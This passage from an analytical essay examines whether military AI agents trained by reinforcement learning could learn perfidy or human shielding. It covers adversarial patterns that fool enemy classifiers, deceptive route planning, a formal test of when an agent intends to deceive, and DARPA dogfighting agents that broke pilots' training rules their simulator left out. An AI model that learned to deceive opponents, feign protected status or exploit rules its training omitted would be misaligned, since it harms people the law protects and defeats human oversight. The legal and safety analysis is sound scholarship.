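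The functional reading also needs a limit. A classifier may label an ordinary truck "civilian vehicle" simply because most trucks are civilian. Henderson, den Dulk and Lewis (2015), in *Emerging Technology and Perfidy in Armed Conflict*, point out that military land vehicles, crewed or not, don't have to carry identifying marks, although they must not carry false ones. So if the enemy spares an unmarked robot truck because of the classifier's default label, the truck has not invited that restraint. The paper similarly treats an underwater drone shaped like a fish as closer to camouflage than to perfidy if the enemy ignores it because it does not look like a threat. Distinguishing such cases from the convoy requires asking what the vehicles did to obtain the label, as well as how the label affected the enemy.

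### Noise that reads as "medical"

The convoy's transponder codes have a public meaning, and a human listening in would identify the convoy as medical transport, as the classifier does. White, Kwik and Velenczei also describe a version in which the convoy broadcasts what seems to be random noise, but the enemy's system identifies it as a medical convoy's signature.

This is possible because a classifier learns what a medical convoy looks like from statistical associations in examples, not from a written rule, and some of those associations mean nothing to a person. In the best-known demonstration, which Kwik describes, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made a 3D-printed turtle in 2017 with a surface pattern designed to mislead Google's image classifier. Any person would have recognised it as a turtle, but the classifier labelled it a rifle with about 90 per cent certainty,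 even when the researchers turned it round. In 2019 the Chinese company Tencent embedded an imperceptible pattern in the picture on a roadside screen, and passing Tesla cars switched on their windscreen wipers. Neither experiment involved protected status, but the technique works the same way whichever label the designer wants.

The rules on emblems would probably not cover such noise, because it is not a recognised sign. It is also harder to say that the noise invites anybody's confidence. White, Kwik and Velenczei think it does in the relevant sense if the attacker deliberately engineered it to make the enemy's system treat a target as protected and then exploited that treatment. They compare this to displaying a false emblem, and say the outcome would depend on intent and knowledge.

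Kwik's earlier article distinguishes between two aims an attacker may have. He may want the enemy's system to output a particular protected label, such as "civilian" or "ICRC personnel", or he may only want his soldiers to go unrecognised. In the second case he does not care what the system calls them, and often he cannot find out. Kwik thinks an intent to abuse the law would be easier to establish in the first case. An agent that learns from results alone would resemble the second. If its score records only how far the convoy got, the agent never receives the enemy's label. It would score equally well with a signal that makes the enemy's system classify the convoy as "medical", one that makes it classify the convoy as "farm vehicle" or one that jams the sensor, provided the signal stops the shooting. The "medical" signal might be perfidy when the convoy attacks, while jamming is ordinary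 electronic warfare.

The three cues in the original scenario also differ in how easily an agent could discover them. Matching a register of protected units would require somebody to enter the vehicles in it or copy a genuine signature, and an agent is unlikely to do either by trial and error. Selecting a humanitarian transponder code could be a single action, but a human must have fitted a transponder that offers the code and would have to explain why. The movement profile needs no special equipment, because an agent that controls the vehicles' speed and spacing can adjust them gradually. Noise needs only a radio with a variable signal. The cues an agent is most likely to find by itself therefore leave the least evidence of a human decision.

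However, an agent would learn to use noise against the classifier in its simulator, and a pattern that exploits the peculiarities of one classifier may fail against another. Unless the training opponent closely resembled the real one, the noise might not work on the battlefield.

### Learning a route that misleads

Experiments on *deceptive path planning* are relevant to the movement profile. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train agents to design paths that hide the true destination from an observer.

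A small example with made-up numbers shows what such an agent learns. A convoy starts at a crossroads in an area where the roads form a square grid. A hospital lies 4 kilometres west and 8 north of it, and an artillery battery lies 4 east and 8 north, so the shortest route to either is 12 kilometres. If the convoy drives 8 kilometres north and then turns east to reach the battery, the first 8 kilometres are also part of a shortest route to the hospital. This hides the convoy's destination from an observer until it turns, without lengthening its trip.

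The convoy can also create a false impression of its destination. Suppose that after driving 8 kilometres north, it turns west and drives 2 kilometres towards the hospital. It is still on a shortest route to the hospital, but if it is going to the battery, it must drive another 6 kilometres, making the whole trip 16 kilometres, 4 more than necessary. An observer who assumes that drivers seldom make detours might give each destination a weight of e^(−d), where d is the extra distance in kilometres. The hospital gets a weight of 1 and the battery e^(−4), or about 0.018. If the observer initially considered both destinations equally likely, they now give the battery a probability of about 2 per cent.

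An agent that loses one point per kilometre would never learn the detour, because taking it scores −16 instead of −12. It would need an extra reward of more than 4 points for doing so. In *Deceptive Path Planning via Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Networks*, Fatemi, Suttle and Sadler (2024) gave their agents a bonus for deception on top of the reward for reaching the goal. Suttle and Sadler worked at the US Army Research Laboratory. Earlier methods typically had to compute a new solution whenever the map changed and assumed that the planner could see the whole map. The researchers instead trained a policy on weighted graphs, which are networks of points in which each connection has a numerical weight. They report that the policy worked on unfamiliar and larger problems without further training, adapted to changes as it ran, and let them set how deceptive it was.

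In most such work the observer does not learn from experience. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) considers one who does, which is closer to a war in which the defenders have already met the convoy once. Within a series of encounters, the agent adapts its policy using feedback from the observer, and training across many series improves its starting policy. In grid worlds and continuous environments, the agent kept deceiving observers as they changed their expectations, and did significantly better than the comparison methods. By the paper's own account, the experiments do not capture the complexity of real planning problems, and settings with several interacting agents are left to future work.

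Both studies show that reinforcement learning can produce deceptive movement, but the researchers made deception part of the objective, so the results do not show that an agent would discover it unprompted. Hiding one's destination is also lawful in itself, as a ruse of war.

An experiment on learned perfidy would have to remove the bonus and change the observer. Suppose the defenders in the example fire on vehicles that seem bound for the battery but spare those that seem bound for the hospital. Suppose also that the convoy's drones can cover the last 6 kilometres from the western turning point, so the convoy does not need to drive back. The convoy would then be more likely to survive if it headed towards the hospital, and a score for reaching a launch position would reward this even if deception were not part of the score. Researchers could test why the route works by repeating the run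 with defenders that fire regardless of destination. Such an experiment would meet all four conditions for discovery, but neither paper reports one.

### If no human intended the betrayal

Suppose that a convoy has learned the deception by itself. Its designers rewarded it for penetrating defended territory and never thought about medical signals, and the commander who sent it did not know it would use them. The defenders' losses are the same as in the original scenario, but it is harder to say who, if anyone, had the "intent to betray" that Article 37 requires.

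One answer is to require that a designer or commander intended the deception. This follows the ordinary meaning of the treaty, and Henderson and colleagues also hold that perfidy consists in deliberately creating good faith. The requirement would not excuse everyone involved in a learned tactic. A designer who noticed the medical signals during testing and kept them because they worked has adopted the deception. So has a commander who sees that the convoy is transmitting a medical code and then authorises the launch. But if nobody notices in time, there is no perfidy on this view, however often the enemy's restraint gets people killed. The requirement also gives developers a reason not to look too closely at how their system wins.

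Henderson and colleagues say it is unclear whether the intentional betrayal must be judged objectively or subjectively. An objective test might help, because one could infer the betrayal from the convoy's conduct, sending a medical signal and attacking under its cover, without reconstructing anybody's thoughts. That test might suit a claim against a state better than a criminal charge against a person. But it would be a bold reading, because ignoring what people meant would leave the word "intent" with little meaning.

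Another answer is to accept knowledge or recklessness in place of purpose. After the first incident, a commander who sends out the same convoy with the same policy can no longer claim that the result was unexpected. The statute of the International Criminal Court gives some support for accepting knowledge. Its general provision on intent covers a person who is aware that a consequence "will occur in the ordinary course of events", which the court's judges have interpreted as virtual certainty. Prosecutors could rely on this provision, though it is open to argument whether it satisfies the separate requirement that the accused intended to betray confidence.

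A commander's responsibility depends partly on how often the policy uses the tactic. Suppose that tests show false medical signals in 95 out of 100 simulated missions. A commander who has read the test report and orders ten missions can be virtually certain that some will involve the deception. If the signals appeared in only 1 mission out of 100, the risk over ten missions would be about 10 per cent. Ordering them might be reckless, but the deception would be far from certain. Retraining may remove the tactic or make it more frequent, so the commander cannot predict what a new version of the policy will do solely from an incident with the old one.

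Recklessness would cover more cases. A developer might know that the simulated enemy respected medical signals, that the vehicles could transmit them and that the score contained no penalty for doing so. Training and fielding the convoy anyway, without checking whether it used the signals, would be taking an obvious risk. Kwik's work on who is responsible when one side tricks the other's AI weapon into striking the wrong thing shows the appeal of such a standard. He distinguishes acting with the purpose of causing harm from acting with knowledge, recklessness or neither. The *Oslo Manual*, a 2020 restatement by a group of experts, makes a hacker responsible as an attacker if he intends a weapon to strike indiscriminately, but not if he merely foresees it. Kwik argues that reasonable foreseeability should be enough for AI weapons, because the weapon's owner often cannot detect the manipulation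 in time.

The argument does not transfer easily to perfidy, because Article 37 mentions intent and the definition of attack that Kwik was interpreting does not. He also thinks harm becomes less foreseeable with time. If somebody tampers with the training of a weapon that the enemy might use a month later, he considers the eventual harm too abstract to weigh in advance. A developer who trains a policy long before anyone knows where it will fight could argue much the same. The present wording therefore probably extends no further than knowledge after an earlier incident, and states that wanted to prohibit reckless perfidy would have to agree on a new rule.

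### Attributing the intent to the convoy

The remaining possibility is to find the intent in the system itself, using a definition of intention that does not refer to a mind. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward et al., 2023) offers one as part of its definition of deception. It uses *structural causal games*, mathematical models with variables for the state of the world, the agents' decisions and the agents' scores, and equations for how each variable depends on others. With these equations, a person can fix one variable by hand and calculate what would have happened to the rest.

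In their framework, an agent believes a statement if it acts as it would after observing that the statement was true, provided that it would act differently after observing that it was false. One agent deceives another about a statement if

- it intentionally causes the other's decision;
- the other believes the statement, and the statement is false;
- the deceiving agent does not believe it.

Their definition of intention builds on the thought that if you do something in order to bring about a result, you lose your reason for doing it once the result is guaranteed anyway. Let π be the policy the agent follows, π′ an alternative policy and U the agent's score. The agent intentionally causes an outcome if that outcome belongs to a smallest set of outcomes Y for which

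E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed as it would have been under π].

The alternative would have done at least as well if the agent had got the outcomes in Y whatever it did, and every outcome in Y is needed for this to be true.

The convoy makes this easier to follow. The numbers are again invented. The convoy scores 1 if it reaches its launch position and 0 otherwise. It always gets through when the defenders hold fire, and gets through 20 per cent of the time when they shoot. They hold fire in 90 per cent of missions if the convoy transmits the medical signal, but only in 10 per cent if it stays silent. Its expected score is

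- 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92 with the signal;
- 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 without it.

If the convoy stays silent but the defenders' decisions are held to what they would have been with the signal, they again hold fire in 90 per cent of missions, and the convoy scores 0.92. Silence no longer lowers its score, so by this definition, the convoy intended to make the defenders hold fire when it transmitted the signal.

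The definition also covers mixed purposes. If the same signal kept the vehicles in formation, a silent convoy would do equally well only if both the defenders' restraint and the formation were guaranteed. Because the restraint would be necessary, the convoy would still intend it. But if the defenders' guns could not reach the road, a silent convoy would do equally well with nothing guaranteed, and any restraint the signal caused would be a side effect.

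The other conditions hold too. The defenders' system acts as it would if it had observed that the convoy was medical, and it would have fired if it had observed that the convoy was not. The statement that the convoy is medical is false, and the convoy does not believe it, since its behaviour does not depend on the vehicles being medical. So the convoy deceives the defenders under this definition, even though no human intended the deception.

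Perfidy requires more than deception. Ward and colleagues illustrate their definition of deception with a weak army that defends its position as a strong army would, so that its enemy does not attack. Such a bluff is a lawful ruse of war. Whether a deception is perfidious depends partly on which false statement the enemy believes. If the defenders' system holds fire for both medical vehicles and harmless ones, its restraint alone does not show whether it took the convoy to be medical or merely harmless, and only the first belief concerns legal protection. Investigators could check the label the system recorded, or test whether the convoy also triggers responses reserved for medical vehicles, such as clearing a route. They would also have to examine separately whether the convoy exploited that restraint to kill.

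The calculation also doesn't create a defendant, because the law of armed conflict addresses states, armed groups and people, and the International Criminal Court tries only people. In slides for a talk, published by ISMLLW (2025), a society for military law, Boothby listed "anthropomorphising" among his closing concerns, along with the meaning of "think", "confidence" and "belief". A United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons adopted guiding principles in 2019 that also warn against treating such weapons as human. A formal definition of intention avoids some of that danger because it makes no claim about a machine's inner life, but a court that punished someone for an intention found only in the machine's policy would be punishing them for something they did not intend.

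The more realistic use is as evidence. If a state blames a deception on an accident of learning, White, Kwik and Velenczei think assessing that claim will require access to the system and its design history. With a good simulator, investigators could repeat the calculation above to test whether the medical signal was useful because of the defenders' restraint. If it was, the signal was a tactic rather than a malfunction, though this would not show that anybody knew about it. Market regulators face a similar problem with trading programs, because the law often depends on intent.

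Without such evidence, people tend to infer perfidy from the result. Henderson and colleagues give the example of the Australian warship *Sydney*, which in 1941 came so close to the disguised German raider *Kormoran* that it lost every advantage, and sank after the fight that followed. Some people reasoned that no sensible commander would have come so close unless the Germans had feigned surrender or an emergency. In 2009 a commission of inquiry spent about 34 pages on these theories and found no evidence for any of them.

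### Whether a responsible human can always be found

A common reassurance about autonomous weapons is that some human will always be responsible for what they do. Boothby's slides make this plausible by listing, in addition to commanders and operators, system designers, manufacturers, suppliers, procurement staff, testers, legal reviewers and those who pass information to users. For each, one can ask whether an act was part of the person's duties and whether he or she failed to do it to the required standard. With the learned convoy, somebody chose a practice opponent that respected medical signals, somebody left the score without a penalty, and somebody approved the weapon without checking how it won. Very likely, at least one of them fell short of the required standard.

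But these people would be responsible for careless design, testing or review, and it is possible that none of them committed perfidy. A tester who failed to notice a medical signal did not intend to betray anyone's confidence. A finding of poor testing would not establish whether the tactic itself was unlawful, and another state could adopt it. Several people's failures do not add up to the missing intent either. The designer may have known that the vehicles could send the signal, the tester that they sent it and the commander that they would attack, without any of them knowing all three.

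The reassurance is therefore sound only in the sense that states can hold people to account for how they build and use learning weapons. There will not always be a person who committed the violation that the machine appears to have committed.

International negotiations have concentrated on the first of these. According to the Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, the agreed principles call for human responsibility throughout a weapon's life cycle, effective accountability and a thorough legal review of new autonomous weapons. Since 2023 the UN expert group has been developing a "rolling text", a draft that collects points of consensus and prepares for a possible binding agreement. The group issued one version on 12 May 2025. It is unclear whether the draft under negotiation in 2026 addresses tactics that a weapon learns for itself. The agreed principles would apply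 to the people who trained, reviewed and fielded the convoy, but they leave open whether its conduct could be perfidy if none of those people intended it.

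## Dogfighting agents that broke pilots' training rules

The cyber-defence agent and the robot convoy are only scenarios. The closest observed case is a contest of simulated dogfights in August 2020, in which a trained agent beat an experienced fighter pilot with a manoeuvre that pilots' training rules prohibit. Those were safety rules and the agent deceived nobody, but it developed the manoeuvre through reinforcement learning in a simulator that did not include the rules.

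DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the AlphaDogfight Trials to find out whether AI could learn close-range air combat. Eight teams built agents to fly a simulated F-16. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe in *AlphaDogfight Trials* how their employer, the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, built the simulator and supplied practice opponents. At the first trial, in November 2019, the agents could barely keep their aircraft flying. Nine months later Falco, an agent from a small company, Heron Systems, beat Lockheed Martin's agent 16 kills to 4 in the final round and went on to face a human.

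The pilot, known only by his call sign, Banger, had graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course and had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16. He never managed to fire a shot, and according to *DARPA*, Aviation Week's report on the event, he lost all five dogfights in about ten minutes. The Center for Public Integrity reported that Falco turned towards its opponent at once, flew straight at it while firing, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision.

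In training, pilots may not pass within 500 feet of each other or fire from more than 135 degrees off the target's tail, where 0 degrees is directly behind the target and 180 is head-on. The simulator had neither limit. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed the programme for DARPA, told Aviation Week that both aircraft "were violating routinely".

### Why head-on attacks scored well

The best account of how such a tactic arises comes from the runner-up, Lockheed Martin. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) describes the rewards the company used to train its agent, PHANG-MAN. Heron's rewards may have been different, but PHANG-MAN's are still relevant because it also beat a graduate of the instructor course 5–0, partly with head-on shots.

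The simulator had no bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a cone 2 degrees wide that extended from its nose. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

D = (3000 − d)/2500 if d was between 500 and 3,000, and zero otherwise.

This gives 0.2 at 2,500 feet and 1 at 500 feet, so a shot did five times as much damage at the closer range. The formula does not include angle, so a shot at the opponent's nose did as much damage as one at its tail. The gun did no damage at less than 500 feet, but there was no penalty for flying that close. An engagement ended after five minutes or when one aircraft had lost all its health, either through gun damage or by flying below 1,000 feet. Pope and colleagues do not list collision as a way to lose.

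An untrained agent would hardly ever get its opponent into such a narrow cone, so Lockheed added intermediate rewards for flying in promising ways, a method called reward shaping. DeMay and colleagues warn that reward shaping often encourages behaviour that is unintended or "not in the spirit of the game". Lockheed trained three policies with different rewards, and a fourth, the policy selector, to choose which of them should fly.

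One of the three, the control-zone policy, aimed for the position behind the opponent that fighter pilots traditionally seek. Its reward depended on two angles, both divided by 180 so that they ran from 0 to 1. The first, θ, measured how far the agent's nose pointed away from the opponent. The second, φ, measured how far the agent was from the opponent's tail, like the angle in the training rules. The reward for position was

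(θ − 2) · S(φ) − θ + 1, where S(φ) = 1/(1 + e^(−18(φ − ½))).

S switches smoothly from close to 0 when the agent is behind its opponent to close to 1 when it is in front. When the agent points straight at its opponent, θ is 0 and the reward becomes 1 − 2S(φ).

The other two were "shooter" policies, one aggressive and one conservative. Lockheed replaced this reward for both with −θ^(4/9), which depends only on where the agent's nose points. The table shows the reward each kind of policy received for pointing straight at its opponent.

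| Where the agent is | Control-zone policy | Shooter policies |
|---|---|---|
| Directly behind the opponent | +1 | 0 |
| Level with its side | 0 | 0 |
| Directly in front of it | −1 | 0 |

The shooters' highest possible score from this term was zero, which they could get from any direction. Pope and colleagues report that the shooters therefore learned to attack from all sides, including head-on. They lost reward whenever the opponent's gun pointed at them, so the success of a head-on pass depended on aiming better than the opponent. The control-zone policy also had a penalty for coming too close, but this was meant to stop the agent from overshooting a target it was chasing, and it faded out when the agent was in front. Lockheed's training did not penalise close head-on passes as such.

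The first six versions of the policy selector lost reward for being anywhere except directly behind the opponent, and the seventh dropped this penalty. In 300 test matches, the sixth version won 95 more than it lost, and the seventh won 111 more than it lost. The seventh also had one more policy to choose from, so the improvement may have had nothing to do with the penalty.

Benjamin Bell, Falco's lead developer, told Aviation Week that trading shots with Lockheed's agent, PHANG-MAN, paid off. Both aircraft were doing damage, but Falco gained whenever PHANG-MAN's aim slipped out of the cone for a fraction of a second. PHANG-MAN scored 7 per cent more shots in their final, but did less damage with them because it fired from farther away. Inside 800 feet it tended to break off to get a better position for the next exchange, while Falco kept attacking. Pope and colleagues suspect that a training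 shortcut caused this caution. They had given the aircraft ten times the normal health to make practice fights last longer, which probably made future position look more valuable than it was in the real contest.

The agents did learn to respect one limit, the minimum altitude of 1,000 feet. Bell said that at earlier trials Heron's agents had gone below it in almost half of defensive situations. An aircraft that went below it lost the fight, so Heron concentrated on fixing this. When Banger descended to the minimum in the last fight to exploit the old weakness, Falco stayed above it. Lockheed also penalised flying too low, and its final agent lost none of its 300 test matches that way. The score did not include the 500-foot separation, although it would have been just as easy to measure as the altitude.

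### How far ahead the agent looked

The expected reward J(π) introduced earlier counted every step equally. Training often multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ is slightly below 1, so that distant rewards count for less. Lockheed used γ = 0.99. The weights of all future steps then add up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the agent is trained roughly as if the future lasted 100 steps.

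The three flying policies acted 50 times per second, so their 100-step horizon lasted two seconds. A reward two seconds away was worth 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, of an immediate one, and a reward ten seconds away was worth less than 1 per cent. The policy selector chose only ten times per second, so its horizon was about ten seconds.

A head-on pass is short enough to fit within either horizon. Two jets approaching each other at a combined 1,200 miles per hour, or 1,760 feet per second, cross the whole scoring range from 3,000 to 500 feet in 1.4 seconds. The Center for Public Integrity explained that the 500-foot rule exists partly because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may suck the wreckage into his own engine. In the simulator the fight ended with the kill, so an agent could not have learned about this danger even with a much longer horizon. It also could not have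 learned about harms that arise only in later fights, such as an enemy's loss of trust.

### What the pilot's habits were worth

Banger thought his training had put him at a disadvantage. He told Aviation Week that he might not be comfortable risking a collision or taking a shot from the front, and that "the AI would exploit that". If he was right, Falco benefited because its opponent followed a rule that Falco did not have, much as someone who feigns surrender benefits when the enemy follows the rule against attacking people who surrender.

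Falco can hardly have learned to exploit this rule, though. Heron trained it over about five weeks, in billions of dogfights against a league of 102 other agents that had no reason to follow human training rules. So the second condition for discovery, that the practice opponent holds back because of the act, was probably not met. The head-on pass must have worked for other reasons, and unlike a feigned surrender, it kept working against opponents that followed no such rule. Over the three days of the final, Falco killed other agents 213 times and died 16 times.

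The 5–0 score does not show how much Banger's habits mattered either. Falco won 80 per cent of its fights against Lockheed's agent. A pilot as good as that agent would lose five fights in a row about one time in three, since 0.8^5 is 0.33. Javorsek's remark that both aircraft broke the limits also suggests that the habits did not always restrain Banger.

A better test would match Falco against two versions of one opponent, only one of them trained to stay 500 feet away and never shoot from the front. If Falco did better against the restrained version, the difference would measure how much it gained from its opponent's restraint. Without such a test, the trials are good evidence that an agent will break a rule left out of its training if doing so helps it win, but only weak evidence that it will gain an advantage from an opponent who follows the rule.

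### Safety rules and the law of armed conflict

The 500-foot and 135-degree limits exist to keep pilots alive in peacetime exercises. They would not apply in real combat, and Banger said he would love an autonomous aircraft to take the frontal shot against a real enemy. Calling Falco's tactic specification gaming would be harsh when the people Falco was meant to help might want that tactic. The tactic also involved no betrayal, because Falco sent no false signal and its opponent could see the attack coming.

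The violations were also easy to measure. A simulator tracks the position and orientation of both aircraft, so it can check the distance and angle at every step, and a designer can add a penalty based on either with a line of code. Perfidy is much harder to measure, as the example of the two motionless soldiers showed. Even if agents can learn to keep 500 feet apart, they may not be able to learn not to betray an enemy's confidence.

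### Real jets with rules

DARPA's next programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), put learned agents into a real aircraft, the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that agents from four developers flew it in December 2022 against simulated opponents with simulated weapons. The first dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot took place in September 2023 and were announced the next spring in DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024). Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reported that the aircraft began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose encounters, coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

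The training rules applied this time, whereas Defense News noted that the earlier simulated agents had not yet been trained to follow them. In Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024), Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the test pilot school, defined trust in an agent as whether it achieves the objectives of a dogfight while complying with pilots' norms. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* quotes a DARPA video in which a speaker says there were "no violations of the training rules" in the test campaign. The safety pilots on board never had to take over.

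How the agents came to comply is only partly public. In a statement reproduced in FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*, DARPA said that researchers had "pioneered new methods to train and test AI agent compliance" with safety requirements and combat training rules, but it did not explain the methods. Other accounts suggest that the teams combined changes to the training, hard limits in the aircraft and tests that an agent had to pass before it could fly.

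The evidence that the training changed comes mainly from Shield AI, which bought Heron in 2021 and supplied some of the agents. In Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an engineer recalls that on early flights the pilots found the AI too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb for limiting closing speed according to distance, and the engineers built this constraint into the training. He reports that precision and safety improved immediately. It is unclear whether the constraint was a penalty, or whether the agent also lost reward for breaking the 500-foot and 135-degree rules.

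The hard limits were built into the aircraft. The War Zone describes "safety trips", code that kept the X-62A within its permitted flight envelope, helped it avoid collisions and restricted the use of weapons. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) said this system let the team fly updated agents within hours. Shield AI also mentions criteria for breaking off an engagement, such as going below 10,000 feet or within 1,000 feet of another aircraft.

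Valpiani said the agents moved to live flight only once simulations showed they were routinely safe, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Shield AI expected its agents to win more than 90 per cent of the fights they started with an advantage and die in fewer than 10 per cent of those they started at a disadvantage. Nobody has published how many agents failed the tests.

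A penalty in training can change how the policy flies, while a hard limit only stops the aircraft from breaking the rule, and the policy may keep steering for a head-on pass until the limit intervenes. An agent could have a clean record because it learned the rule or because something else enforced it, and the public accounts don't report how often the safety trips intervened. The closest approach was 2,000 feet, four times the distance the training rule requires, so these flights may never have put the agents in a position where breaking the 500-foot rule would have given them an advantage.

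It is also hard to tell how much obeying the rules held the agents back, because the Air Force and DARPA have classified the results of the September 2023 dogfights. Fortune (2024) reported that by May 2024 about two dozen similar flights had followed, and some versions of the AI were already beating human pilots. This suggests that agents can obey such rules and still win.

### Freezing the policy before use

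If a military freezes a weapon's policy before using it, the weapon cannot learn anything new from the enemy, but it can still commit violations it learned in training. The organisers of the AlphaDogfight Trials did not let the agents learn during the events, while Banger was free to adapt and did. Falco had already learned its head-on pass in training, and freezing its policy preserved that behaviour.

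Freezing a weapon makes it easier to check, because testers can run the same version thousands of times and what they find remains true of that version. They still have to test it against opponents who show restraint, since a tactic that depends on such restraint will not appear in trials without it.

A frozen version may also soon be replaced. During the X-62A campaign, engineers retrained the AI daily, and pilots switched between versions of an agent in the air. In Have Remy, a project in which Lockheed Martin's agents flew the X-62A to evade simulated missiles, engineers developed and tested updates within hours (The Aviationist, 2026). Each version stayed unchanged while it flew, but retraining can change a policy's tactics, so a military that relied on freezing would have to repeat the relevant tests and legal review after every update.

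### What learned pilots could do by 2026

*A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) describes dogfighting as the most common task in research on learned air combat, and as a geometrical problem limited by what aircraft and pilots can physically do. Such a problem suits reinforcement learning, but it leaves out nearly everything that the law of armed conflict protects. The AlphaDogfight simulator, for example, contained two aircraft and no civilians, medical transports or pilots who had surrendered.

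The agents that flew in ACE could choose from many manoeuvres but had almost no choice of means. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) explains that they controlled the stick, rudder and throttle. The other aircraft supplied its own position and movements, so the agents did not have to find it with sensors, and the developers had to work with a fixed task and fixed sets of observations and actions. An agent with these controls cannot broadcast a civilian transponder code or send a false message. It could rock its wings, as intercepted aircraft do to show that they will comply, but this would be useful in training only if the practice opponent recognised the signal and held its fire. Nothing in the published descriptions suggests that any opponent did.

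More recent tests have mostly extended what the agents can observe and which tasks they perform. In April 2026 the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 training jet 27 times over eight flights, according to AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a parallel project that tested "enhanced safety rules", which stop an autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits set by its users. The Have Remy researchers cared more about whether behaviour learned in simulation carried over to the real aircraft than about whether the agents dodged every missile, which was sometimes impossible. They told Aerospace America that the behaviour did carry over.

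These were all test flights, and public reports do not describe a learned dogfighting agent in operational service. Certification was one obstacle in 2024, when Valpiani said that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify machine learning for controls that flight safety depends on, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. The Air Force still wants large numbers of autonomous aircraft to fly alongside its crewed fighters, and is converting six more F-16s into test aircraft. In a follow-on programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, DARPA plans to study combat between several aircraft with incomplete information.

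Search predicts that future agents will have far more varied observations and actions than those in ACE, possibly including higher-level decisions such as which target to attack first. An agent that chooses its targets might still have no way to send a false signal. If designers also gave it control of the radio and the transponder, it could pose as a civilian aircraft. Whether it learned to do so would depend largely on how its practice opponents treated civilian aircraft.

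## A drone that learns to fly where civilians are

The dogfighting agents could steer and shoot but had almost no means of sending a false signal. An agent that can only steer could still learn human shielding, because that only requires choosing where to fly. Suppose a drone has to get past an air-defence battery whose crew are reluctant to shoot when wreckage or a stray missile could land on people. If the drone trains against such a crew and scores a point whenever it survives, routes over towns will score well. The drone isn't deceiving the crew, who can see that it is a military aircraft and hold fire because of the people underneath it.

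### What the law prohibits

Article 51(7) of Additional Protocol I prohibits a party to a conflict from directing the movement of civilians to shield military objectives or operations. It also prohibits using their presence or movements to "render certain points or areas immune from military operations", including in attempts to shield, favour or impede such operations. The drone does not direct the movement of civilians, so the second prohibition is the relevant one. Because that prohibition covers attempts, flying over the town could be a breach even if the crew shot the drone down.

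Article 28 of the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 uses similar words but protects fewer people. It covers "protected persons", meaning those in the hands of a warring party or occupying power of which they are not nationals. It could apply if the drone sheltered over a foreign town that its own army occupied, but not if the enemy held the town, because the residents would not be in the hands of the drone's side.

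The customary rule is broader. ICRC's *Rule 97. Human Shields* prohibits the practice in civil wars as well as wars between states, and its supporting evidence includes military manuals of the United States, which never joined the Protocol. The Rome Statute, which established the International Criminal Court, makes human shielding a war crime only in wars between states. It covers using civilians to shield "military forces" as well as points and areas, so it fits a moving drone better.

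To convict someone of that crime, prosecutors must show that the accused "moved or otherwise took advantage of the location" of civilians or other protected people. They must also show that he intended to shield a military objective from attack, or to shield, favour or impede military operations. Case Matrix Network's *Art. 8(2)(b)(xxiii) Protected persons as shields*, part of an online digest of international crimes, classes this intention as a specific mental element.

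Using detainees as human shields is unlawful even if nobody is hurt. *The use of human shields* (McQuade, 2025) reviews the cases of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the only international criminal court to have heard several accusations of human shielding. One case concerned the Hotel Vitez in Bosnia, the headquarters of a Croat force. After the hotel was shelled in April 1993, soldiers reportedly placed hundreds of Bosnian Muslims in front of it and watched them for up to three hours. A witness recalled a soldier telling him to sit there and let his own people shell him. The appeal judges held that using detainees in this way violates the Geneva Conventions "regardless of whether those human shields were actually attacked or harmed".

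McQuade infers that people can be unlawfully used as shields without knowing it, because the rule protects them from the risk of harm as well as from harm itself. This seems right, and it matters for a drone that crosses a town at night while residents sleep. But the hotel case involved detainees, and the charge was inhuman and cruel treatment. The tribunal never tried human shielding as a separate crime, so its judgments are only indirect authority on residents who are free to leave.

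The law also helps explain why the tactic works. Article 49 of the Protocol defines "attack" to include violence in defence, so the battery's crew are carrying out an attack when they fire at the drone. Article 57 requires them to cancel the attack if they can expect civilian losses that are excessive in relation to the military advantage. Unlike the ban on shooting someone who surrenders, this duty depends on the circumstances. The crew might lawfully fire at a drone on its way to bomb an ammunition depot, but have to hold fire if the drone is only taking photographs.

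Under Article 51(8), a violation by one side does not release the other from its duties towards civilians, so a crew who realise that the drone is exploiting the town must still weigh the danger to the people who live there. The protection the drone gains this way need not weaken with repeated use, as a deception can. Soldiers who have met several false surrenders may stop believing in surrender, but the civilians in the town are real, so the crew have the same reason to hesitate on every flight.

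### Using civilians and merely operating near them

Armed forces often operate near civilians, and this alone is not human shielding. The ICRC concludes that the prohibition requires someone to place military objectives and civilians together intentionally, with the "specific intent of trying to prevent the targeting" of those objectives. A drone that crosses a town because its target lies on the far side does not fit that description, even if the defenders hold their fire.

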